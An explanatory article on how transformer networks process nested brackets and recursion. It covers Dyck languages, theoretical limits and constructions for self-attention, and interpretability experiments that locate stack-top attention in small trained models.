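# How Transformers Handle Nested and Recursive Structure

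## What are nesting and recursion, and how are they looked for inside a transformer?

Nesting means placing a unit inside another unit of the same kind, such as brackets inside brackets, a clause inside a clause, or a function call among the arguments of another call. Recursion is a way of processing nested input. A recursive procedure solves a problem by applying itself to the problem's smaller parts, at any number of levels, and saves unfinished work to return to later. Compilers and proof assistants use recursion heavily.

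Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, have no such facility built in. They "do not call themselves", as Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024) write in *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*. They still close brackets and trace variables through code, often without a mistake. Correct answers alone don't show how they do this, because such answers can come from a procedure that works at any depth of nesting or from one that works only at the depths in the training data.

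### Two small inputs

Someone reading the string `([{}])` one symbol at a time has to keep the following in memory:

| Symbol read | Brackets still open | Nesting depth | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| `[` | `( [` | 2 | `]` |
| `{` | `( [ {` | 3 | `}` |
| `}` | `( [` | 2 | `]` |
| `]` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| `)` | none | 0 | none |

Nesting depth is the number of brackets opened and not yet closed at a given position. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) illustrates it with the same string. The same brackets are open after the fourth symbol as after the second, because the curly brackets have opened and closed, and nothing that follows depends on them. Only the most recently opened bracket that is still open determines which closing bracket may come next.

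The program `k=2; j=k; w=j; print w` follows an example from *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025). A forward reader can work out each value as it reads the line: k is 2, so j is 2, so w is 2. It needs a table of every variable so far, since any of them could be in the final query. A backward reader starts from the query and finds that w stands for j, j for k, and k for 2, holding one name at a time. The chain length is 3, counting the assignment that holds the constant. The forward reader needs a larger table for the programs that Wu and colleagues gave their model, which have sixteen assignments. Many of these are irrelevant to the query, and some branch off the queried chain (`b=j`, for example).

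Matching nested brackets requires keeping track of every open bracket and closing the most recent one first. Following the chain backwards requires no such record, because once j has replaced w, w is no longer needed. Programmers call this tail recursion, and it amounts to a loop. Success on chains is therefore evidence that a model can repeat a step, but not that it can set work aside and come back to it.

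### Dyck languages, counters and stacks

Researchers mostly study bracket nesting through the Dyck languages, the sets of correctly balanced strings. Dyck-k has k types of bracket and no limit on nesting depth. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, defines it with three rules:

$$S \to \epsilon, \qquad S \to SS, \qquad S \to (_i\, S\, )_i \quad \text{for each type } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } k$$

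A balanced string is empty, or two balanced strings side by side, or a balanced string inside a matching pair. Dyck-(k, D) contains only the balanced strings whose nesting depth never exceeds D. Chomsky and Schützenberger published a theorem in 1963 that connects Dyck languages to every context-free language (roughly, any language generated by rewriting rules like those for balanced strings). Each context-free language can be obtained from some Dyck language by filtering it with a pattern that needs only finite memory and then relabeling the symbols.

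With one type of bracket, a counter is enough memory. It goes up by 1 at each opening bracket and down by 1 at each closing bracket, and the string is valid if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. With two types, a separate counter for each type is not enough. In `([)]`, both counters stay at zero or above and end at zero even though the string is invalid, because they don't record the order in which the brackets opened. More generally, Merrill points out that the number of settings a counter machine can reach grows polynomially with the length of the input, while Dyck-k with two or more types needs exponentially many. After 20 opening brackets of two types, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible histories, each with its own required closing sequence. After the same 20 brackets, three counters that each move by at most 1 per symbol can reach no more than 41^3 = 68,921 settings.

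A stack, a memory in which the last item put in is the first taken out, keeps track of the order of the brackets. Each opening bracket is added to the stack (a push), and each closing bracket removes the newest item (a pop) and has to match it. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) describes this scanning procedure, in which the nesting depth is the number of items on the stack. The top item is the most recently opened bracket that is still unclosed, and it determines the type of the next closing bracket.

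Capping the nesting depth makes the number of possible stacks finite, but that number can still be far too large for a network to list. A stack of at most D items has 1 + k + k² + … + k^D possible contents, so in principle a machine with finitely many states can handle Dyck-(k, D). For k = 2 and D = 3, that makes 15 states. Sharma and colleagues trained their base models on Dyck-(20, 10), where the sum passes ten trillion, and the largest of those models had only 135,424 parameters. A network of that size has to exploit the nested structure instead of storing every case. A stack is one compact way to do this, since its memory grows only in proportion to the number of unclosed brackets, as *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) notes. A depth cap is also fairly realistic for natural language, which rarely nests beyond a small constant number of levels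 according to linguistic work cited in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In bracket experiments each bracket is a token, and in language models a token is usually a word or a piece of one. The model turns each token into a vector, which starts the residual stream at that position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. A layer consists of attention, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

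Attention works through heads, several of which usually run side by side in a layer. From the vector at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying with a learned matrix. It compares the query at position i with the keys at i and all earlier positions, and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\text{query}_i \cdot \text{key}_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(\text{query}_i \cdot \text{key}_l)}$$

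The head then adds the values, weighted by these numbers, to the residual stream at i. (Real models include a scaling factor and one more matrix, which don't matter here.) When one score is much larger than the others, the head in effect copies from a single position, as it would need to do to read the top of a stack. When all scores are equal, the head averages the values, which can be used for counting. For example, if each opening bracket has the value 1 and each closing bracket −1, the mean over the first four symbols of `([{}])` is 2/4, and multiplying by 4 gives the nesting depth, 2.

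After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually follow more probable. The model's predictions on Dyck strings are easy to score because at most one closing bracket is valid at any position.

A transformer applies the same weights at every position but different weights in every layer, as Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. This matters for recursion because an operation learned in layer 3 is not available in layer 4 unless training puts another copy there. Looped transformers are the exception, because they apply the same block of layers several times in one forward pass.

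### Three tests for recursion

Zhang and colleagues explain recursive functions with an example from arithmetic. Write the number one as I and the successor of n as S n, so that three is S (S I). Addition then needs two rules: add I m = S m, and add (S p) m = S (add p m). Three plus one runs like this:

add (S (S I)) I → S (add (S I) I) → S (S (add I I)) → S (S (S I))

The same rule unwraps each level until the base case ends the descent. Every S left outside waits for the sum inside it. And the procedure would work unchanged on a number with a thousand S's. Each of these features gives a test for a trained model:

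1. Reuse: one operation serves every level.
2. Resumption: the model saves unfinished work and resumes it in last-in-first-out order.
3. Extrapolation: performance continues past the nesting depths in the training data until some resource runs out.

Extrapolation is the easiest to check because it requires only the model's answers. Research on human and animal learners relies on it too. The experiments in *Discovery of a Recursive Principle* taught people sentences at low levels of embedding, then tested them on sentences with one more level, where memorised sentences would not help. *Recursive sequence generation in crows* explains that shallow tests are weak evidence of recursion, because with only two pairs of brackets a bird could succeed by combining learned pairings with a preference for certain positions. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) describes a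 small transformer that failed to extrapolate. It was trained on nesting depths 0 and 1, and it was right on every flat input of length 1,000 but wrong every time on `((id))`, which is five tokens long. Adding deeper examples to the training data enabled it to handle nesting up to depth 7, but it then lost its ability to handle long inputs.

A system that fails past a certain depth may still be following a recursive procedure. Watumull, Hauser and colleagues argue in *On recursion* (2014) that recursion is a property of a procedure, not of its output. A machine that computes π but has room for only two digits still follows a rule that determines the third, while a table of two digits doesn't, and giving both more room would reveal the difference. Experimenters can give a looped network more room by running it for more iterations than it ran in training. One criterion in *Think Shallow, Solve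 Deep* (2026) is that accuracy on instances harder than any in training should rise with these extra iterations, though the paper warns that behavioural criteria of this sort don't establish which algorithm the network learned. An ordinary transformer can't be tested this way, because a layer added after training wouldn't have learned what to compute.

Correct nested output also does not prove that there is a stack. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, taught adults to produce nested sequences and found that their timing and errors fitted a queue, a first-in-first-out memory, better than a stack. To produce a stored A B C in reverse from a queue, a person steps through the list to C, starts again and stops at B, then starts again and takes A, so each item comes faster than the one before. A transformer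 does not have to store the opening brackets at all, because its attention heads can reach the whole input, but it has to work out which brackets are still open and which of those is the newest. Resumption in a transformer therefore requires a mechanism that picks out the pending items in the right order, which could be a literal stack of vectors but need not be.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a hand-built network for Dyck-(k, D), the language of balanced brackets with k bracket types and nesting depth at most D. In each round, the network removes adjacent matching pairs from the remaining brackets. On `([{}])`, it removes the curly pair, then the square pair, then the round pair. The number of rounds needed depends on nesting depth rather than length, so `([][][])` takes only two rounds even though it is longer. The network runs D rounds and rejects the string if any brackets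 remain. It passes the test of reuse only partly, because it applies the same operation at every level up to D but fails at depth D + 1.

### Shortcuts, and why the answer comes in degrees

A depth-bounded shortcut is a computation that gives the right answers up to some nesting depth or chain length but has no procedure for continuing beyond it. The crudest kind uses a separate mechanism for each level. Zhang and colleagues describe something close to this in models they trained on trees. The models find the root by stripping off a fixed number of parentheses, and different attention heads specialise in different nesting depths.

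Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" more broadly, for any network that reproduces a step-by-step computation with far fewer layers than there are steps. Such a network can be exactly right. For example, a single layer can tell whether a switch is on or off after many toggles by counting them all at once and checking whether the total is odd. So skipping steps is not by itself a sign of a bound. However, the shortcuts their models learned were brittle on sequence lengths absent from training.

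Any real transformer can handle only a limited depth of nesting in one forward pass. A twelve-layer model carries out twelve rounds of attention whether the nesting depth is 2 or 200. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) lists this limit on computation among the features a theory of transformers should capture. Writing out intermediate tokens lifts the limit. The number of levels a model can handle need not equal its number of layers, since two layers can be enough for Dyck strings of bounded nesting depth. The limit on nesting may instead come from numerical precision or from what training happened to find. Since no model can handle unlimited recursion in a single pass, it is more informative to ask how many levels a model processes with the same mechanism, and what fails beyond them.

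### Looking inside

Researchers can measure a model's accuracy at each nesting depth from its outputs, but they have to examine its internal computations to learn whether different depths share mechanisms.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity, such as nesting depth, from a model's internal vectors. If the probe works on new inputs, the vectors contain the information in readable form, but the model may not use it. Sharma and colleagues report this gap between presence and use for nesting depth. One reason to keep probes simple is a result by Sutter and colleagues, cited in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), that sufficiently expressive maps can align any network with any algorithm.

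Ablation removes a component or direction from a running model to measure how much worse the model performs. A large drop suggests that the model depended on the removed part, provided that removing a random part of the same size does less harm. If performance doesn't drop, the model may not have depended on that part, or a second component may carry the same information.

Attention knockout is a narrower intervention that masks one connection, so that a position can no longer read from one chosen earlier position. At a closing bracket, an experimenter can block access to the stack top and compare the result with blocking some other position. If performance collapses only when the stack top is blocked, the model depends on that connection. This does not show how the model identified the right position, which may have happened in earlier layers.

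Activation patching copies internal vectors from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, the prefixes `([{}` and `(({}` end in the same symbol at the same nesting depth, but the next closing bracket must be `]` in the first and `)` in the second. Researchers can repeat the second run, replacing the vector at the final `}` with the one from the first run at a different layer each time. Information about the top of the stack has reached that position by the layer where the prediction flips to `]`. Because the two prefixes differ only in bracket type, the experiment doesn't test how the model tracks nesting depth. Wu and colleagues similarly patch runs on programs, changing the constant at the root of a chain and looking for the places where inserting the altered vectors changes the answer.

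The direction of the copy can affect which components are found. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), putting clean vectors into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted vectors into a clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. In the paper's example, a neuron depends jointly on two inputs, one for "Nobel" and one for "Peace". Restoring finds only the neuron, because neither input is enough alone, while corrupting finds the neuron and both inputs.

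Interventions can also produce misleading support for a hypothesis. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions push models into internal states that natural inputs do not produce. It showed with synthetic examples that these states can activate hidden pathways whose output happens to confirm the hypothesis. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen when patching along a single direction. The direction can combine a part that differs between the inputs but affects nothing downstream with a part that affects the output but normally stays constant. Patching along it then changes the answer through a route the model was not using. Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. Replacing the whole vector at a position with one from a real run avoids this problem,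 but the patched run still combines activations that no single input would have produced together.

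## What can a transformer with a fixed number of layers compute on nested input?

A transformer's architecture sets limits that training cannot remove, and some of them can be proved mathematically. The two best-known results on nested brackets are a proof that a transformer of fixed size fails on Dyck languages and a construction of a two-layer transformer that generates them up to any chosen nesting depth. Both are correct, and they don't conflict because they make different assumptions about nesting depth and normalisation.

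### Hahn's limit

The stronger of the two negative results in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) concerns hard attention, where a head reads only the position with the highest score. Hahn shows that no such transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads can decide whether brackets balance in strings of every length, even with only one type of bracket. Hahn assumes nothing about the MLPs or the size of the weights.

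The proof takes an arbitrary network and constructs inputs that it must get wrong. Suppose a head gives some position a very high score whenever that position holds `(`. Putting `(` there makes the head read that position, whatever the lower-scoring positions contain. Hahn shows that fixing a small fraction of the symbols can control first-layer heads across the whole string in this way, so that each head depends on only a few of the symbols that remain free. Each first-layer output is then a function of a few input symbols, so we can treat these outputs as the new input and repeat the argument on the second layer, and so on to the top. At the end, most of the string is still free to vary, but the output depends on at most c free symbols, where c doesn't grow with the length of the string.

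To apply this to brackets, the adversary begins by setting the first fifth of the string to `(` and the last fifth to `)`. The whole string can still be balanced or unbalanced, depending on the middle. Flipping one free bracket that doesn't affect the output turns a balanced string into an unbalanced one, so the network gives both strings the same answer and is wrong about one of them.

That first move relies on unlimited nesting. In a string of 1,000 brackets, it makes the first 200 opening brackets. If the language caps nesting depth at D, then D + 1 opening brackets in a row already put the string outside the language, so the adversary's move reveals the answer. Hahn makes the same point about the language of n a's followed by n b's. A single a in the second half shows that a string is not in the language, and a hard-attention transformer can recognise the language by checking for one.

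The result for ordinary softmax attention is weaker. With fixed weights, attention scores stay within a bounded range, so in a string of length n no position receives more than a constant multiple of 1/n of a head's attention. Replacing one earlier symbol therefore moves the final vector by an amount of order 1/n. In a long prefix that ends in a closing bracket and whose most recent unclosed bracket is `[`, changing that `[` to `(` changes which closing bracket must come next but barely moves the final vector. Hahn assumes that the step from vector to prediction is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that a small change in the vector causes at most a proportionally small change in the prediction. Under this assumption, the predictions for the two prefixes become indistinguishable as n grows.

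Hahn proves that for two bracket types, a model's cross-entropy stays worse than the best possible value by a constant. Cross-entropy measures how much probability a model gives to the symbols that actually follow. The result does not limit accuracy, because a model that gave 50.1% of its probability to the right closing bracket and 49.9% to the wrong one would have poor cross-entropy and still pick correctly every time. According to Hahn, proving limits for softmax attention as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

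The softmax result also implies little about any particular length. To put half its attention on one position when the other 999 all have the same score, a head must score that position higher by ln 999, about 6.9. With 999,999 others, the gap must be about 13.8. A fixed network eventually can't produce a large enough gap, but the required gap grows only logarithmically with input length.

### One layer per level

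Hard attention is enough to process nested input if the nesting depth is at most some fixed D. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* proves this by constructing a network with D + 1 layers. The pair-removal network in *The Transformer Cookbook* is based on this construction.

Each layer has to find neighbours among the brackets that earlier layers have left unmatched. The vector at each position records the bracket's type, whether it opens or closes, its position as a fraction i/n of the string length, and two flags, one for "matched" and one for "error". One head looks left and gives position j the score

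$$\frac{j}{n} - m_j$$

where m_j is 1 if the bracket at j already has its match and 0 if not. Unmatched brackets have positive scores and matched ones have scores of zero or less, so the head picks the nearest unmatched bracket on the left. A mirror-image head does the same on the right. The MLP then compares types. An opening bracket with a closing bracket of its own type as its right-hand neighbour sets its "matched" flag, and the closing bracket does likewise from the other side. If the types differ, both set the error flag. If both brackets open or both close, nothing changes.

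In the first layer, the `[` in `([{}])` has `{` on its right, so it stays unmatched. In the second layer, its attention head skips the matched curly pair and finds `]`. The last layer checks for error flags and unmatched brackets. On `([)]`, which a pair of counters would wrongly accept, the first layer detects `[` next to `)` and sets an error flag.

The first D layers have identical weights, so a looped transformer could store one layer and apply it as many times as the nesting required. An ordinary transformer needs D separately trained copies. The looped version wouldn't contradict Hahn's result, because the number of layers applied would grow with the input.

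Another drawback is that the design matches an opening bracket to its partner by attending to later positions, which a language model that predicts the next token can't do.

### Counting, then matching

The second construction in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* attends only to the left and uses two layers, regardless of the maximum nesting depth D. The first layer computes the nesting depth at every position, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

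Take the prefix `([{}` with D = 3. The nesting depths at its four positions are 1, 2, 3 and 2. (The paper also adds a start token that counts as an open bracket, so that the second layer has something to find when no real bracket is open. The example works the same way without it.)

A head in layer 1 averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, which gives d/i at position i, where d is the nesting depth. For the input "((()", the results are 1/1, 2/2, 3/3 and 2/4. The first three all equal 1 although the depths differ, so the network has to undo the division before it can use the depths.

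It does this with the MLP and layer normalisation, a standard step that subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its spread. Given 1/i as well, which another head or the positional encoding can supply, the MLP forms the pair

$$\left(\frac{d}{i},\ \frac{D+2-d}{i}\right)$$

At position 4 this is (2/4, 3/4), and at position 2 it is (2/2, 3/2). The second pair is exactly twice the first, so both point in the same direction, and normalisation rescales them to the same length. (The MLP includes the negative of each number too, so the mean is already zero and subtracting it does no harm.) What remains is a vector of length 1 with the angle

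$$\theta(d) = \arctan\left(\frac{d}{D+2-d}\right)$$

which depends on nesting depth alone. For D = 3, nesting depths 1, 2 and 3 become angles of about 14°, 34° and 56°.

Depth is represented as an angle because attention compares positions by multiplying a query with a key. If depths were plain numbers, a position at nesting depth 2 would attend more to a position at depth 3 than to another at depth 2, since 2 × 3 is more than 2 × 2. Two vectors of length 1 have the largest dot product when they point the same way, so with angles the highest score goes to positions at the same depth.

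In layer 2, the head at position i gives position j the score

$$20D^2\,(v_i \cdot v_j) + 2o_j + \frac{j}{n}$$

where v is the depth vector and o_j is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. With n = 6, the length of the finished string, the scores from position 4 are:

| Position | Symbol | Nesting depth | Depth match | Opening bonus | j/n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 169.5 | 2 | 0.17 | 171.7 |
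| 2 | `[` | 2 | 180.0 | 2 | 0.33 | 182.3 |
| 3 | `{` | 3 | 166.2 | 2 | 0.50 | 168.7 |
| 4 | `}` | 2 | 180.0 | 0 | 0.67 | 180.7 |

The `[` at position 2 is selected, and the second MLP uses its type to allow `]` as the next symbol. The MLP also allows any opening bracket because the nesting depth is still below 3.

The latest opening bracket at the current nesting depth is always the stack top. If the stack top raised the depth from d − 1 to d, another bracket could open at depth d only after the depth fell back to d − 1, which would close the stack top. When several opening brackets share the current depth, the term j/n selects the latest. In `[]{`, both opening brackets are at depth 1, and the head at position 3 must attend to `{`.

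This network can find the most recent unclosed bracket in the input whenever it needs it, so it never builds a stack. Each position therefore needs only on the order of log k numbers per layer. A recurrent network needs on the order of D log k, because it has to carry all the unclosed brackets in one state. Two-layer models trained on Dyck strings often develop a second-layer head that attends to the most recent unclosed bracket.

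The construction does better on the tests for recursion than one might expect from two layers. It uses the same matching operation at every level, and after an inner pair closes it returns to the right outer bracket. The depth cap D appears only in constants, in the angle formula and the factor 20D². An extension in the paper's appendix replaces D with the string length n in the angle formula and gives n to the network as input, so the same two layers can handle any nesting depth that fits in n symbols. Hahn's softmax result does not apply to this extension because layer normalisation can magnify a tiny difference by a factor proportional to n, which breaks the result's Lipschitz assumption. According to the paper, training may not find this version.

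Two layers are also close to the minimum. *The Transformer Cookbook* cites a proof that no one-layer transformer recognises Dyck languages unless its size grows with the length of the string.

### Why long strings strain precision

At position i, layer 1 represents nesting depth d as d/i and nesting depth d + 1 as (d + 1)/i. The difference is 1/i, so neighbouring nesting depths crowd together as the string gets longer. The difference is 0.25 at position 4 and 0.001 at position 1,000. (Every symbol changes the nesting depth by exactly 1, so only every second value can occur at a given position. The real gap there is 2/i, and it shrinks just as fast.)

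Multiplying the average at position i by i to recover the depth also multiplies any error by i. If the true average at position 1,000 is 0.010 and the head returns 0.012 because its attention isn't perfectly even, the network computes a nesting depth of 12 instead of 10. At position 4, the same error of 0.002 would change the computed depth by 0.008.

Separating steps of 1/i takes only about log₂ i binary digits, so 10 digits are enough for a thousand positions and 20 for a million. The proofs in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* allow precision to grow at this rate. The paper also shows that hard attention requires some growth in precision, even when nesting depth never exceeds 2.

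The second layer also has a precision problem. The paper describes its matching head as hard attention, which a softmax only approximates. With the scores in the table, a softmax would put about 84% of its weight on the `[` and most of the rest on the final `}`. In a string of 1,000 symbols, two opening brackets at the same nesting depth can be two positions apart, with scores that differ by only 0.002. The head would give them almost equal weight unless the network multiplied all the scores by a large factor. For the pair-removal network, which relies on the same kind of small positional difference, the paper uses a factor on the order of n log(nD). A larger cap also pushes the angles closer together, so the depth-match term has a multiplier that grows with D².

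### Shortcuts to automata

With a cap on nesting depth, checking brackets becomes a case of simulating a finite automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states by a fixed rule as it reads each symbol:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here σ_t is the symbol at step t, and q_t is the state after reading it. For Dyck-(k, D), the states are the possible stacks. A transformer could simulate the automaton with one layer per step, but a string of T symbols would then need T layers.

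Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each input length T, that simulates the automaton exactly while the number of layers grows more slowly than T. They look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with T, the number of states and the number of symbols, to exclude networks that memorise every possible string.

The first theorem in "Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" is that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on T symbols with a number of layers proportional to log T. Each symbol acts as an instruction that maps every state to a next state, and the network merges neighbouring instructions. In `([{}`, the first two symbols merge into "push `(`, then `[`", and the last two into "leave the stack as it was". A second round merges these into "push `(`, then `[`", which gives the stack after all four symbols. Each round doubles the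 number of symbols that a merged instruction covers, so 100 symbols take seven rounds, whatever the nesting depth.

The width of the vectors in this construction grows in proportion to the number of states, and the width of the MLPs grows with the square of that number. Dyck-(20, 10) has more than ten trillion possible stacks, so this general construction is useless in practice for brackets on that scale.

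Their second theorem shows that, for many automata, the number of layers need not depend on the input length T. It uses a 1965 result by Krohn and Rhodes that automata break down into simple components, much as whole numbers break down into primes. For a large class of automata, called solvable, the components are counters that wrap around and memory cells that a symbol can reset. One transformer layer can simulate either kind, and the number of layers needed to connect them depends only on the number of states. Even an automaton with five states falls outside this class if its symbols can rearrange those states into any order. For automata outside the class, a constant number of layers would be enough only if two complexity classes, TC⁰ and NC¹, were equal, which is widely thought to be false.

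These general guarantees are far from tight for brackets. The second theorem gives a network with on the order of |Q|² log |Q| layers, where |Q| is the number of states. For the 15 possible stacks of Dyck-(2, 3), that expression comes to several hundred, while counting and matching takes two layers. Liu and colleagues note that for bounded Dyck languages, the number of layers can be independent of both the input length and the number of states. The count-then-match network is a shortcut in their sense, and it stays small because it uses the nesting structure without representing each possible stack separately.

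### Grammars with more than brackets

Brackets show which symbols belong together, but in most grammars a reader has to work this out. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a restricted version of this harder problem. In its grammars, a start symbol expands into other symbols, which expand in turn, and after exactly d rounds only words remain. No symbol can contain another of its own kind, so there is no recursion and the language is finite. Dyck-(k, D) falls outside this class because its strings can be arbitrarily long without nesting more deeply, as when `()()()` is extended with more pairs.

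One transformer construction for a grammar with d levels has d ordinary layers followed by 5d + 7 feedforward layers, which process each position separately. For a grammar with three levels, it has three ordinary layers and 22 feedforward ones. The network assigns almost all its probability to words that can legally come next. The ordinary layers work upwards from the words. In each one, an attention head gathers the symbols that make up a phrase, and the MLP looks up which higher-level symbol expands into them. The feedforward layers then work back down through the unfinished phrases to find which words may follow.

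An automaton for the same grammar would need a separate state for every combination of unfinished phrases, so its number of states would grow exponentially with d. An earlier construction by Zhao and colleagues needed a number of layers proportional to the length of the longest sentence, which can also grow exponentially with d.

The saving requires a separate attention head in every layer for each possible shape of the sentence's tree. The heads use fixed weights that depend only on position, so they can't use the words to find where a phrase ends, and the grouping has to be built in. The number of shapes depends on the grammar. If every symbol could freely expand into two or three others, there would be 1,872 shapes for trees with three levels and more than six billion for trees with four. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on the grammar prevents tight bounds for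 real text. Their result shows that layers can correspond to levels of a grammar when few tree shapes are possible. It mostly doesn't cover parsing in the usual sense, where the words determine the tree.

### From existence to training

Hahn's theorem applies to every transformer that meets its assumptions, no matter where the weights came from. Each construction shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may settle on different weights or fail to find a good solution.

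Liu and colleagues tested this on 19 automata, training transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, some model exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length. In a separate experiment on Dyck-(4, 8), where training revealed only the top of the stack, the best accuracy was 100%. These figures are for the best of many runs, usually 20. Training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy they had gained. The results show that training can find accurate shallow solutions, but they don't show that it does so reliably or that the solutions match those in the proofs.

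The transformers' accuracy fell sharply on Dyck strings longer than those in training, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed perfectly accurate. Randomly shifting the position labels during training improved the transformers' accuracy, but it remained below the LSTM's.

The toggle-counting shortcut suggests one reason. Each toggle is written as a 1, and the MLP has to determine whether the total number of 1s is odd or even. Training sequences of 100 random bits contain about fifty 1s, so a total of 85 rarely occurs in training. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell at rare totals. A recurrent network that flips a single bit at each 1 avoids this problem because it never computes the total. The count-then-match network also depends on an intermediate quantity, the nesting depth, so a trained version could lose accuracy at depths that were rare or absent in training.

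*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* reports more success with longer strings, depending on how the network encoded positions. The models trained on Dyck-(8, 10) strings of up to 700 symbols, then had to predict closing brackets in strings of 701 to 1,400. With two or more layers, all three encodings gave near-perfect accuracy at the training lengths. On the longer strings, accuracy stayed near-perfect only with the encoding that used a single number proportional to position, like the i/n in the proofs. The two standard encodings, learned vectors and sine waves, failed on those strings.

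With the proportional encoding, two-layer models scored above 94% on longer strings in all 16 languages tested, which had up to 128 bracket types and nesting depths up to 15. But a language model trained on Wikipedia text did worse with this encoding than with learned vectors, with a validation loss of 1.55 compared to 1.31.

In all these tests, the longer strings had the same maximum nesting depth as the training strings, so a model trained on Dyck-(8, 10) never had to handle brackets nested more than ten levels deep.

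## How does a small trained transformer find the bracket it must close?

Trained two-layer transformers close brackets accurately at the lengths and nesting depths they saw in training. The count-then-match construction shows one way they could do this, in which a second-layer head attends to the top of the stack. Attention weights are the obvious place to check whether trained models learn something similar.

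### Attention on the stack top

In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) trained two-layer models with four heads per layer on strings of up to 50 brackets. One head in the second layer gave almost all its attention to the most recent bracket still open or, when none was open, to a start symbol placed before the string.

They also trained the same model without the start symbol. On Dyck-2 strings of 40 to 50 brackets, this version was almost perfectly accurate too, but its attention rarely matched the stack top throughout a string. A transformer can therefore close brackets correctly in some other way, at least at lengths it has trained on. On longer strings of 76 to 100 brackets, however, the version without the start symbol got only 14.5% of strings entirely right, compared to 93.3% for the version with it.

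An attention pattern also doesn't prove that the model depends on what the head reads. Sharma and colleagues tested for this dependence by intervening on two-layer models with one head per layer. They trained their base models on 10,000 strings from Dyck-(20, 10), averaging about 147 symbols, with a maximum of 512. The models' vectors had 16, 32 or 64 numbers, and the smallest model had 15,424 parameters.

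The main measure is long-distance accuracy, which counts only closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening partners. On 1,000 new strings, the base models scored between 98.2% and 100%. Four other models, all with vectors of 64 numbers, each trained on 200,000 strings with more bracket types, deeper nesting or both. All scored above 99.8%.

At each closing bracket, attention in the first layer spreads widely over the earlier positions. In the second layer (the paper's "layer 1", since it numbers layers from 0), attention concentrates on the stack top, the most recent bracket still open. At the final `}` of `([{}`, for example, a second-layer head attends to `[`. In the harder variants, the second-layer head gave the stack top between 98.3% and 99.0% of its attention on average, compared with the 1.3% to 1.7% it would have received if attention were uniform.

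This pattern forms early. In the widest base model, stack-top attention and accuracy were both close to their final levels after 5,000 of the 500,000 training steps.

A first-layer head must attend widely to count brackets, but many other computations would also produce wide attention. The second-layer pattern is more specific, and attention knockout can test whether the model depends on it.

### Masking one connection

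Sharma and colleagues block a connection by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. Its weight becomes zero, and the softmax scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. When the connection to the stack top is blocked, a head that had 98.6% of its attention there spreads all of it over positions that previously received 1.4% in total. The head then passes on a mixture of irrelevant brackets.

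| Language | Long-distance accuracy | Accuracy lost by masking the stack top | Accuracy left | One guess among all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20, 18) | 99.99% | 95.4 points | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30, 14) | 99.81% | 96.5 points | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40, 10) | 99.93% | 97.7 points | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40, 18) | 99.86% | 97.2 points | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The average loss is 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting each loss from the original accuracy gives the fourth column, which is very close to the accuracy of random guessing among the bracket types. If the model had a usable second copy of the type, such as a stack in the residual stream, accuracy should have stayed above that level, unless the wrong brackets now coming through the head outweighed it.

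Masking a randomly chosen connection reduced performance by only 0.014. This shows that masking does little harm in itself, but it's a weak control because nearly every other connection carried almost no attention to begin with. The drop is also close to the chance that a random choice lands on the stack top, about 1 in 70, so it may reflect only those cases.

### Where the bracket type arrives

Masking shows that the connection is necessary, and activation patching can show when the type of the bracket on top of the stack reaches the position where it is needed. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket in a string and kept the pair of strings if the model, given the altered one, predicted a closing bracket that was wrong for the original. They saved the residual stream from the original run at five points: after the embedding, and after the attention and the MLP in each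 layer. Then they copied one saved vector at a time into the altered run.

Copying the vector at the closing position had no effect at any of the first three points. From the fourth point on, after second-layer attention, it restored the right answer every time. Copying vectors from up to three positions on either side had almost no effect.

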